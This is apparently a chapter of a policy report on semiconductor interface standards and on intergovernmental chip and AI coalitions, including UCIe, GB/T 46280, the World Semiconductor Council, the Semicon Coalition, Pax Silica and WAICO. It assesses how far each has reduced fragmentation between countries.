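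However, export controls cannot be the whole explanation. The China Chiplet League began two years before the broad US chip controls of October 2022, though after the first measures against Huawei. In June 2022, *Interface Technology and Standardisation in the Context of Chiplets* (Wang, Sha and Wang, 2022) proposed a route to standardisation aimed at global leadership for China's chip industry. The first author had founded a company that designs chip interfaces, so he stood to gain from such a programme.

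The controls also affect chiplets more than they affect the standards. According to Yoshida and Lorenz, updated US rules restrict certain uses of chiplets because combining dies from several foundries could help China build AI processors to rival those it can't import. For standards work, the United States has loosened the controls. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule to keep them from impeding American companies' participation and leadership in standards (Federal Register, 2024). The rule exempts certain technology and software that companies release for a standard that is public or intended for publication. Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024) explains that the exemption applies even when the recipient is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations under special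 export restrictions, which includes Huawei.

The agency reasoned that the danger of US companies losing leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024). UCIe probably qualifies under the rule, because the consortium publishes its final specifications. A Chinese company may therefore help design the interface but still be unable to buy the die it wants to connect.

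ACC's organisers also wanted to control costs and coordinate Chinese companies that package chips and make the boards beneath them. These aims are reasonable but don't require a separate interface, because UCIe has a version for ordinary packages and two of China's main packaging companies are UCIe members. A design suited to what Chinese suppliers already do well might be cheaper, but nobody can tell by how much without published prices for comparable chips.

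There is less evidence about patents. UCIe offers patent protections to its members, so a company that only downloads the specification may not get them. A Chinese firm that feared losing its membership would have some reason to want a domestic alternative. But a Chinese standard doesn't remove the risk of infringement either. The association's test standard includes a warning that some of its contents may involve patents and a disclaimer of responsibility for identifying them.

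### Announcements and products

The public evidence of UCIe adoption is mostly plans. By 2024, several companies had announced ready-made UCIe circuits that chip designers could license. In August 2026, AMD announced UCIe 1.1 support for some of its Versal RF chips, which combine programmable logic with radio circuits. According to ServerNews' *AMD Versal RF FPGAs to get UCIe 1.1 support* (2026), these chips are due in the last quarter of 2027, more than four years after the consortium released UCIe 1.1.

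ACC and GB/T 46280 have had launch events and have lists of supporters, but there is little sign of chips on sale that use them. GB/T 46280 has been in force only since March 2026, and new chips take years to design, so the lack of products is not yet a sign of failure. The association's test standard suggests that work on UCIe in China has gone beyond written specifications, because its drafters make AI processors and included procedures for testing finished silicon as well as for simulation. It doesn't show that anyone in China has sold a UCIe chip.

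Shipments of UCIe products alone would not show that the standard reduces fragmentation, because a company can use UCIe for convenience between two of its own dies without opening its package to other suppliers' chiplets. Better evidence would be a product that combines chiplets from independent suppliers, or a chiplet that one supplier sells to several competing customers.

### A place in both camps

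Many Chinese organisations have been involved with both UCIe and GB/T 46280. Huawei's American research company joined UCIe, while its chip designer, HiSilicon, took part in the launch of GB/T 46280. The China Electronics Standardization Institute also attended that launch and then helped to draft the test standard based on UCIe. This resembles dual support in the example of ten countries, but joining a consortium for $5,000 costs far less than designing a second link, so membership is weak evidence of what a company will build.

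The test standard is better evidence that UCIe has narrowed the split. It appeared six months after China published its national design, GB/T 46280, so its drafters could have built on that design, but they chose UCIe. Open membership may have helped, since two of the drafters, UniVista and Akrostar, were on UCIe's 2024 member list. But Biren, MetaX and Hygon were not on the list and could still use UCIe because the specification is public, so open publication may have helped as much as open membership.

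Neither kept China from writing a national standard. Excluding Chinese companies would probably have made the split worse by giving them a stronger reason to rely on GB/T 46280. However, there is no excluded group of similar companies to compare them with.

On the convergence scale, UCIe has reached step 4, a common specification, among the companies that build to it, including some in China. It has not reached step 5, as the consortium was still working towards what it called a robust compliance mechanism in 2024. Convergence between UCIe and GB/T 46280 is at about step 2, because the two standards share protocols and much of their vocabulary but appear to need different physical links.

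## Semiconductor forums between governments: which lasted and which lapsed

Chip companies wrote UCIe themselves, but governments set tariffs, subsidies and encryption rules for imported chips, so the companies have also looked for regular access to officials. The oldest forum for this is the World Semiconductor Council, where the industry associations of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and mainland China agree on recommendations and present them to their governments at a yearly meeting. The United States helped start three newer forums in 2021 and 2022, and EU states formed their own coalition in 2025.

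### From a trade dispute to a yearly meeting

The council grew out of a trade dispute between the United States and Japan. In the 1980s American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of selling chips below cost abroad while Japanese customers bought few foreign ones. In a 1986 agreement Japan promised to prevent this dumping, and in a side letter it acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The US government decided that Japan was not complying and in 1987 imposed 100% duties on about $300 million of Japanese goods. In 1991 the two countries replaced the agreement with one that ended in 1996.

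By then the chip business had spread well beyond two countries. According to JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, the American and Japanese industries therefore agreed to create a council with more members, and the European and Korean industries joined them for its first meeting in Hawaii in April 1997. An association could join only if its government had abolished tariffs on chips or promised to do so.

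The World Semiconductor Council now works under an agreement that its member associations signed in June 1999 and amended in 2005, according to its 2026 joint statement. Its government counterpart is the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors. According to the US Trade Representative's page *Semiconductors*, the United States, Japan, Korea and the European Commission set up the meeting, and Taiwan and China joined later by endorsing the objectives of a joint statement. Taiwan attends as "Chinese Taipei", and the word "authorities" in the meeting's title presumably also makes its attendance easier, since China does not recognise Taiwan's government.

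The two bodies follow a yearly cycle. A joint steering committee of the six associations meets in February, company executives adopt the council's recommendations in May or June, and officials consider them in October. The associations take turns hosting the council, and the host's delegation provides the chair. Antitrust lawyers attend the whole council meeting, because competitors who discuss their market can easily break the law. The October 2018 round, which JEITA helped host near Tokyo, involved more than 20 meetings and over 130 participants.

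Neither body seems to have missed a year. The council held its 30th meeting in June 2026, one for each year since 1997. The governments held their 18th meeting in 2017 and their 25th in 2024, meeting annually through the pandemic and the US–China trade war. In *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector*, Wolff (2022) addressed representatives of all six governments and industries in Nagano on 18 October 2022, 11 days after the United States imposed its broad chip controls on China. China's delegation has been absent at least once. The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman’s Summary* (2015) lists only the other five delegations in San Francisco, although the Chinese industry had hosted the council in Hangzhou five months earlier.

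### Tariffs, encryption and subsidies

The council's recommendations take effect only if the governments accept them and each then changes its own law or negotiates a change with others. The governments have done this most often on tariffs.

In 2005 all of the six except China signed an agreement to drop duties on multi-chip packages, which hold several chips in one housing. Customs officers had been charging duty on the package even when each chip inside would have entered free. The industry then moved on to multi-component chips, which combine chips with parts such as sensors. At the 13th government meeting the industry proposed including more types of chip in free trade agreements, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Leaders & Governments To Strengthen Global Industry*. The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman’s Summary* (2014) shows multi-component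 chips on the agenda in Fukuoka, following a recommendation the council had adopted in Taipei in May. In December 2015 more than 50 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to remove tariffs on 201 information technology products, including these chips.

The council deserves some credit for raising a narrow technical item with the right officials year after year, but it is hard to tell how much, because the WTO deal covered many products besides chips and many other industries lobbied for it.

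The council has also worked on definitions. Two customs services can charge different duties on the same chip if they classify it differently, even when their tariff schedules match. I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Leaders Reach Agreement on Policy Agenda* describes a recommendation to simplify the definition of semiconductors in the Harmonized System, the list of product codes that customs services use worldwide. This is an attempt at a shared vocabulary, step 2 on the convergence scale, but the council can only recommend changes because the World Customs Organization maintains the list.

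More recently the council has had setbacks on tariffs. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include the design files that chip companies send between countries. That moratorium expired after members failed to renew it in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and the council called for its immediate return. In January, President Trump had signed two proclamations on semiconductors and critical minerals, and SEMI (2026) responded with a statement on tariffs for advanced chips. The council's June statement asked only for a "more predictable trade environment" and named no country. It needed the consent of both the American and Chinese associations, which left little room for stronger wording.

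Encryption is more directly related to the problem of competing national rules, because a country that requires its own algorithms or certificate can force a chipmaker to design a separate version for that market. The council's encryption principles ask governments for market access, transparency, open procedures and the use of international standards. The governments have taken up this language, and their chair's 2024 summary described voluntary international standards as the best route to well-tested cryptography. They also exchange information about national measures, which the council says has improved mutual understanding. Encryption has been on the agenda for more than ten years, but the council does not name a law that any government has changed as a result of this work.

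Subsidies, the third subject, are the clearest example of how far a government can accept a recommendation without acting on it. In 2017 the governments agreed in Busan to support the industry's guidelines on regional support, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Agreement on Regional Support Guidelines Headlines Meeting of Global Semiconductor Industry, Governments* (2017). Under the guidelines, public support should be transparent and should not discriminate or distort trade or investment. The two bodies then reviewed 42 support programmes in two phases. In 2023 they began a third phase with 12 more programmes, which they discussed in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025.

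These reviews had some value because governments often fail to report their subsidies to the WTO as they should, but they did not stop the subsidies. The United States passed its CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with about $52 billion for the industry, and the EU's Chips Act followed in 2023. Even the exchange of information is now in doubt. The six governments disagree about what counts as a support programme, and by June 2026 they had not indicated that they would hold another workshop at their October meeting in Sapporo. The council has asked them whether they want to finish the third phase, start a fourth or make the exchange informal.

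### Water and gases

The council has come closest to writing standards in its environmental work, which gets little attention. Its working group on water has defined a common formula for the rate at which factories reuse water and a standard template for reporting it. Five of the six associations collected data for 2024 as a trial. The members also share a list of best practices for perfluorinated gases, which chipmakers use to etch circuits and which warm the climate. They aim to raise the reduction rate for these gases from 82.6% in 2022 to 85% by 2030, and they count emissions by a method from the UN's climate panel.

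The formula is a common measurement method, so on this narrow matter the council has reached step 4, a common specification or test. Using the formula is voluntary, and the council publishes combined figures rather than results for each company. Regulators can still ask for their own figures. Still, fierce competitors in countries that restrict each other's trade have agreed on how to count the same thing. It probably helped that no association had to give up an advantage.

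### Three forums that depended on Washington

The newer forums brought together fewer rivals and had more ambitious tasks. The table sets their design beside the council's.

| Forum | Legal form | Who runs it | Main tasks | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Semiconductor Council and government meeting | Agreement between associations; joint statement by governments | Steering committee and rotating hosts | Recommendations, exchange of information | Both continued |
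| Chip 4 | No published founding agreement | No known secretariat | Talks on chip supply | No known meetings |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | Political commitments in joint statements | Officials on both sides, in ten working groups | Early warning of chip shortages, AI terms, export controls and other subjects | No known ministerial meetings |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement | Binding international agreement | Three bodies made up of members' representatives | Plans for critical sectors, emergency contacts | No withdrawal on taking office; later activity unclear |

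In 2022, the United States proposed Chip 4, a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it an alliance and counts it among the forerunners of Pax Silica, but Chip 4 never became a formal alliance. Senior officials met by video in February 2023 as the US–East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group and discussed how to maintain chip supplies in a crisis. South Korea was hesitant from the start because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China and sell much of their memory there, and its government did not want to appear to join a bloc against its best customer. The United States, Japan and South Korea also have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which makes it awkward to sign anything that looks like a treaty.

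All four economies also belong to the World Semiconductor Council, as does China. Leaving China out made Chip 4 smaller and its members' views more similar, but it also made attending politically riskier. Chip 4 produced no standard, and it is unclear whether its members exchanged much information.

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council did considerably more. Ministers and commissioners first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, and their staff worked in ten groups, one of them on technology standards. In December 2022 the two sides announced two arrangements on chips. Under the first, an early-warning mechanism, each would alert the other to signs of a coming shortage so that both could respond before factories ran out of parts. They used it to monitor the gallium and germanium markets after China restricted exports of both metals in 2023. Under the second, they would share information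 about their subsidies, much as the six governments do in the older forum, to avoid bidding against each other for the same factory.

The work on AI produced a list of terms with shared definitions. The first edition, published in May 2023, had 65 terms, and a second followed in April 2024. The list was meant to help regulators and standards bodies on both sides discuss risk in the same words. This is step 2 on the convergence scale, because a company still had to meet the EU AI Act in one market and a mixture of federal policy and state law in the other.

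Unlike both of these forums, the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework has a binding international agreement, which covers supply chains. Fourteen countries signed it in November 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia, but not China or Taiwan. A council draws up plans for critical sectors, a crisis network lets governments reach each other quickly during a shortage, and a third body deals with labour rights. In 2024 the council chose semiconductors as one of its first sectors.

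The agreement is described as binding, but its obligations are limited. Members have to take part in its bodies and consult one another, but they don't have to lower tariffs, accept another country's certificates or share scarce chips. The agreement set up channels for information and didn't change any country's rules.

### What survived the change of administration

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is a reasonable test of whether the four forums could last, because three of them were part of his predecessor's policy.

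The World Semiconductor Council met in Qingdao, China, four months later. Its joint statement (World Semiconductor Council, 2025) records an American delegation and a chairman from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese company that the United States had put on its Entity List in 2022. In Geneva in June 2026, AMD's chief executive led the American delegation, and executives of TSMC, Samsung and a Chinese chip company led other delegations. The next meeting is due in Shanghai in May 2027.

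The Trade and Technology Council's documents remain, but the council appears to be mostly inactive. Its last known ministerial meeting was the sixth, in Leuven in April 2024, where the EU and the United States said they would extend both chip arrangements for three years, into 2027. However, an early-warning mechanism is useful only while officials on each side contact the other. The two sides negotiated over tariffs outside the council in 2025. The council's list of AI terms is still available, but it did not keep their AI policies aligned. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, while the EU went on applying its AI Act.

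As a candidate, Trump promised to kill the Indo-Pacific framework as soon as he took office, but he did not withdraw from its supply chain agreement then. The agreement's legal form may have given it some protection, or he may have found it too harmless to bother with. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* treats the framework as one of the Biden administration's tools for building chip coalitions, and describes the new administration as pursuing its supply chain aims through Pax Silica.

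Industry leadership probably explains part of why some forums lasted and others lapsed. The American delegation to the World Semiconductor Council comes from an industry association, which does not change with an election, and the government meeting receives industry recommendations each October whoever is in office. But the council had also existed for 28 years, long enough for participation to become routine. No government has had to give up a subsidy or an export control to keep its seat, so none has had much reason to leave. These limited demands kept the forum going through 2025, but they also explain why it has changed so few laws.

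### The Semicon Coalition and the EU Chips Act

The Semicon Coalition aimed more specifically to shape one law. Nine EU states founded it in Brussels on 12 March 2025 at the initiative of the Dutch economics minister, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European countries agree to strengthen position in semiconductor industry* (2025). They were the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Belgium, Austria and Finland. Within about six months, all 27 member states supported its declaration, which the Council of the European Union's *Joint Declaration of the Semicon Coalition* (2025) reproduces in full. Its members are governments, but SEMI (2025) reported that more than 75 companies, research organisations and trade associations endorsed the declaration.

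The declaration called for a revision of the 2023 Chips Act, which was meant to help raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The coalition called that target unrealistic and too broad. It wanted three objectives instead: prosperity, resilience and "indispensability", meaning control over some technologies that the rest of the world needs. ASML's lithography machines are the obvious example and give the Netherlands a particular interest in that objective.

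In June 2026 the European Commission published its draft of a new act, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission states in the accompanying explanation that the draft helps to implement the coalition's declaration. The draft follows the declaration closely on industrial policy but poorly on funding.

| What the coalition asked for | What the Commission proposed |
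|---|---|
| Faster permits | Fast-track procedures, with a single application for recognised projects |
| A European supply chain for AI chips | A leading-edge factory that would also combine chiplets, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033 |
| Help in moving research into production | More support for turning pilot lines into factories, and a new programme for photonic chips, which use light |
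| New objectives instead of the 20% target | The three objectives appear, but the draft is still meant to help reach the EU's 2030 target |
| A skills programme | Skills development within the existing network of competence centres |
| Partnerships with like-minded countries | Some projects outside the EU can qualify for strategic status |
| Quicker approval of state aid for joint projects | State aid rules stay as they are |
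| A 2028–2034 budget that reflects the importance of chips | Left to the separate budget negotiations |

Faster permits were perhaps the easiest demand to grant, because they would cost public budgets little. The Commission estimates that the design and permit stages for an advanced factory take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in the main competing countries. If a year's delay adds 5% to the cost, 7.5 months add 3.125%, or €625 million for a €20 billion factory. The only sizeable operating sum in the draft is about €70 million for a platform on which companies would share supply chain data. In November 2026 the European chip industry was still asking for a protected share of the next budget, in ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026).

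None of this is law yet. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) still described the act as a proposal in late October. The European Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body of local and regional governments, adopted its opinion only on 2 December, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*.

The coalition also had less influence than the table suggests, because a revision of the 2023 act was likely without it. The Commission already had to evaluate the act by September 2026, and Science|Business reported that EU auditors had found the bloc "far off the pace" of its target before the declaration appeared. The evaluation then identified many of the same problems as the coalition, including the difficulty of moving from laboratory to factory. The coalition may have contributed the agreement of 27 governments on priorities before the Commission started drafting, and the word "indispensability",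 which appears in the draft's criteria for strategic projects.

The coalition wrote no technical standards. If the act passes, it will replace one EU regulation with another and give national governments a common procedure for recognising and supporting large projects. That could reduce fragmentation inside the EU, where, as the Elcano Royal Institute complains, governments have competed with one another for factories. But it may increase fragmentation for suppliers elsewhere, because the draft would let public buyers in critical sectors weigh security of supply as well as price when buying equipment that contains chips. Foreign chipmakers could then face a new condition of access to the European market, even though the coalition's members also take part, through the Commission, in a forum that has called for open markets for almost 30 years.

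## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The EU also belongs to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China has organised its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 governments founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Neither is known to have issued a technical standard. But either could start setting conditions for companies, and the US government has considered making its partners choose between the two.

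### From seven signatories to 25

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Asia Times, and Taiwan came as a special guest. Christopher Cytera, a chip industry executive writing for the think tank CEPA, thought the membership criteria were unclear. Singapore and Israel had signed although neither controls a major bottleneck in AI, while Taiwan, the leader in advanced chipmaking, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, had not. He concluded that alignment with US foreign policy mattered more than industrial importance.

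The coalition filled some of these gaps within months. Qatar, the UAE and India signed at the start of 2026, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. Ten more joined around the second summit in June, namely the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 24 and notes that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Italy became the 25th signatory at the end of July.

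France initially opposed the EU's entry, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Critics in Europe feared that membership would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and chip policy, and those in the Netherlands worried about ASML's sales to China. Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* reports that the member states' ambassadors authorised the signature in the week of the summit, after settling their differences with France. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. France has not signed separately, so it takes part only through the EU.

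At the same summit, 35 governments signed a broader statement on AI. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) adds that companies joined some sessions. The companies signed neither text, so Pax Silica is an intergovernmental coalition.

| Date | Document | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | AI supply chains |
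| June 2026 | AI Opportunity Statement | 35 | Light regulation, investment and AI exports |
| July 2026 | WAICO founding agreement | 29 | International cooperation on AI and its governance |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Protection of technologies and infrastructure |

### What the members promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and cautious. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Their firmest promise, which covers the full range of AI technology, is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". This does not oblige anyone to sell chips. They set no deadlines or budget and created no secretariat or procedure for settling disputes.

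The declaration contains no technical standard, test or certificate, and it uses the word "trusted" three times without defining it. It sets no conditions for joining and has no rule against belonging to another group. That last omission became important when the State Department drafted its letter about rival initiatives.

The declaration comes closest to setting a rule in its passage on sensitive technologies. The signatories stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect them, so each government keeps its own export controls and may help the others enforce theirs. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the declaration under export licensing requirements, although the text doesn't require a licence for anything. The coalition may be moving toward such requirements.

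NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original version, which also contains a sentence recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence, perhaps to make the text easier for other governments to sign.

The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, requires even less of its signatories. They support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to cooperate on research, energy, minerals and chips. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. A government could sign it whether it has a strict AI law or none, because signing would not require any change to its laws.

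On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a new declaration at a San Francisco retreat for the coalition's founders, hosted by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the coalition. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the seven original signatories of the first declaration and the next three countries to sign it, India, Qatar and the UAE. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign within days, but a Chinese state newspaper still counted ten signatories on 25 November.

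These ten agreed on two categories of things to protect. The first is sensitive technologies, including software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. They also proposed five working groups:

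- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in major industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The State Department described the result as a "common baseline". On the convergence scale, it is an early form of shared vocabulary (step 2) among ten of the 25 members. The working groups would still have to settle whether particular products need a licence, because the categories are too broad for an exporter to tell.

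### Export controls, trusted suppliers and cargo

Export controls are the most likely source of common rules. If the ten governments turned their categories into a shared list of restricted goods, a supplier of chipmaking equipment could check one list instead of several, but it might also lose sales to China. The coalition would then reduce fragmentation among its members but increase it between them and other countries.

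Some alignment already exists without the coalition. Brookings points out that US rules cover certain chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. Washington can therefore restrict those exports whether or not another government agrees. It has been less strict with American companies. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China for a 25% fee. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Cytera, called the policy "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Partners have less reason to adopt a common list of export controls if its main author can exempt itself.

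A definition of "trusted" suppliers would affect companies just as directly, because governments could then limit purchases or chip access to those that met it. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* describes a proposal from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to use cryptography to track the location, control and use of American AI chips continuously instead of through periodic audits. The system builds on US cybersecurity standards, and G42 offered it as a blueprint for other partner countries. It is still only a proposal, but if Washington made such tracking a condition for export licences, one company's design could become a requirement for data centres in many countries.

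The Philippines has agreed to develop an industrial site for Pax Silica in New Clark City. In May, Joshua Bingcang, head of the government agency responsible for the land, said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under US law and that Manila had refused. Helberg replied that he wanted legal certainty for investors and denied seeking diplomatic immunity for American staff. Applying US law there would have given companies in the zone different rules from those in the rest of the Philippines. The site remains in dispute because more than 70 organisations oppose it, mainly over its likely demand for water and electricity and the possible displacement of Indigenous Ayta people.

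The most concrete project is a cargo platform that the State Department wants to test in Panama. Helberg told The National (2026) that it would "reduce friction" in shipping technology between trusted partners. A shipper would supply a cryptographic credential showing where a load of chips or minerals came from. The platform would compare the cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping records, and software would estimate the risk. Qualifying cargo would move through port faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest. Panama's customs officers would still make the legal decision.

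Customs services, ports and shipping companies run their own tracking systems, so the new platform has to exchange data with all of them. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the State Department named no preferred integration standard and left applicants to propose one. If the Panama trial works, the department plans to extend the platform to other Pax Silica economies. The winning contractor's data format could then become a common specification (step 4) without a vote in any standards body. But the department expects to make up to three awards, and if the winners used different formats, a shipper might need several credentials for the same cargo. This would add to the paperwork that the project is meant to reduce.

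It is unclear how much money is available for these efforts. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund. According to Tanner and colleagues, part of that would come from repurposing a fund created under the CHIPS Act. Each award for the cargo platform could be worth up to $50 million, but the public notice listed total funding of $0. Applications closed on 20 August, and as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner.

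### China's organisation

The idea for WAICO predates Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, the day before the 2026 conference opened, 29 governments signed the founding agreement. Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica signatory among them, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

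WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement sets up an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, whereas Pax Silica's members endorsed a non-binding declaration and rely on the US State Department to coordinate them. Beijing describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted specifically to AI. Its stated aims are international cooperation on innovation and governance, and Chinese officials present it as open to countries at different levels of AI development. They have not announced a technical standard, a certificate or a requirement that members align their laws.

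China also has an obvious interest in WAICO. Its companies publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Xi used the launch to promote them as an alternative to dependence on American companies. The offer is practical for a government that can't afford to train its own model, but it may be less dependable than it sounds, since Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A WAICO member that built its public services around those models could then face access conditions set by China instead of the United States.

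Other Chinese initiatives deal more directly with standards than WAICO does. In Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If WAICO adopted the results, it could have a common test. For now the efforts are separate, and WAICO membership doesn't exempt a company from any test.

### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

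Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June, three weeks before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then spoke second at the Shanghai conference, after Xi, and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will help diversify the economy.

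Kazakhstan needs both American and Chinese technology to do that. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 processors, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer, plans a $10 billion data centre complex in Ekibastuz with 100,000 processors. Two of the main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published, but a third, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Kazakhstan has critical minerals to offer in return, which is a large part of why Washington welcomed it.

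In mid-August, Reuters reported on a State Department draft letter that would make this arrangement difficult. *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, The Jerusalem Post's reprint of the Reuters story, says the letter was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, a member of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with what Washington wanted. The draft also urged governments to "choose deliberately". It was undated and did not name China. Kazakhstan was the only state known to have joined both coalitions. The State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

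The letter would have added a condition that Kazakhstan never accepted, since the declaration its minister signed allows signatories to belong to other groups. It would also have applied, as a warning, to governments that had signed only the broader statement and had not yet joined either coalition.

The department had still not sent it by 9 November, according to Alekeyev (2026) in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. There is no later report that it has. Kazakhstan made no public comment and stayed in both. On 2 October its national telecoms company signed an initial agreement with Firebird for one of the planned data centres. On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders. Alekeyev thinks the government is dividing its roles, offering Washington a platform to promote its norms and Beijing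 a presence in the new institution.

This looks like the dual support in the example of ten countries, and so far it has placed little burden on Kazakhstan. The country hasn't had to adopt two sets of technical rules, because neither coalition has any. Companies there are subject to a domestic AI law, in force since January 2026, that makes owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content. Joining the two coalitions did not replace that law or align it with anyone else's.

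The United States doesn't need the letter to put pressure on Kazakhstan, since it could delay the licences for Ekibastuz. But refusing them would hurt an American project and might push Kazakhstan towards Chinese suppliers. Washington would also risk losing access to the minerals it wanted. This could be one reason the draft has stayed a draft, though the State Department hasn't given a reason.

### Should members have to choose?

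Helberg bases his case for a closed coalition on the view that China already uses supply chains as a weapon. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, he warned that "dependency is being used as a leash" and said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". His concern is reasonable, since China has used its dominance in critical minerals to retaliate against US tariffs. If members share details of weak points in their supply chains, they will have reason to keep that information from a government that works closely with Beijing.

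Protecting confidential information is a weaker argument for excluding Kazakhstan now, because the coalition's known commitments are mostly public statements and nobody has shown that WAICO membership gives China access to Pax Silica's confidential information. Members could also restrict sensitive discussions to a smaller group, much as ten of them did in San Francisco. The stronger American motive seems to be to deny China the inputs it needs for the most advanced AI, which Reuters reports is Washington's aim. An exclusive coalition could serve that purpose even if it made common standards harder to achieve, as it did in the ten-country example.

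China objects that exclusion raises costs for everyone. Its embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the new agreement an "exclusive small circle" and argued that shutting China out would lose Western companies markets and slow innovation. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and gives no figures, but its economic point is sound, if limited, because a company that can't sell to China has fewer customers over which to spread its costs. The article doesn't mention that China's own restrictions on minerals also raise costs for its customers.

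Middle powers have a third concern, which has less to do with China. Brookings points out that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" could cover a joint project by Japan, South Korea and European countries to pool computing power or train a model so that they depend less on both superpowers. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose hospitals or factories relied on the models would have had good reason to want a substitute.

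The draft limits the ban to initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's, so a joint research project might be allowed. But the State Department would decide what counted as a conflict, and partners would find it hard to ignore an unfavourable decision. For example, Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The project is meant to make Japan more independent, but it would still need American chips, and Washington could attach conditions to them.

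### A new split or an old one

Most of the division between the United States and China came before either coalition. Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, and earlier chip forums had already begun to separate allies from China. Asia Times describes Pax Silica as the formal version of an alliance that three successive US administrations had been building. China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica began, so WAICO can't have started as a response to it, though the American coalition may later have given Beijing a reason to hurry.

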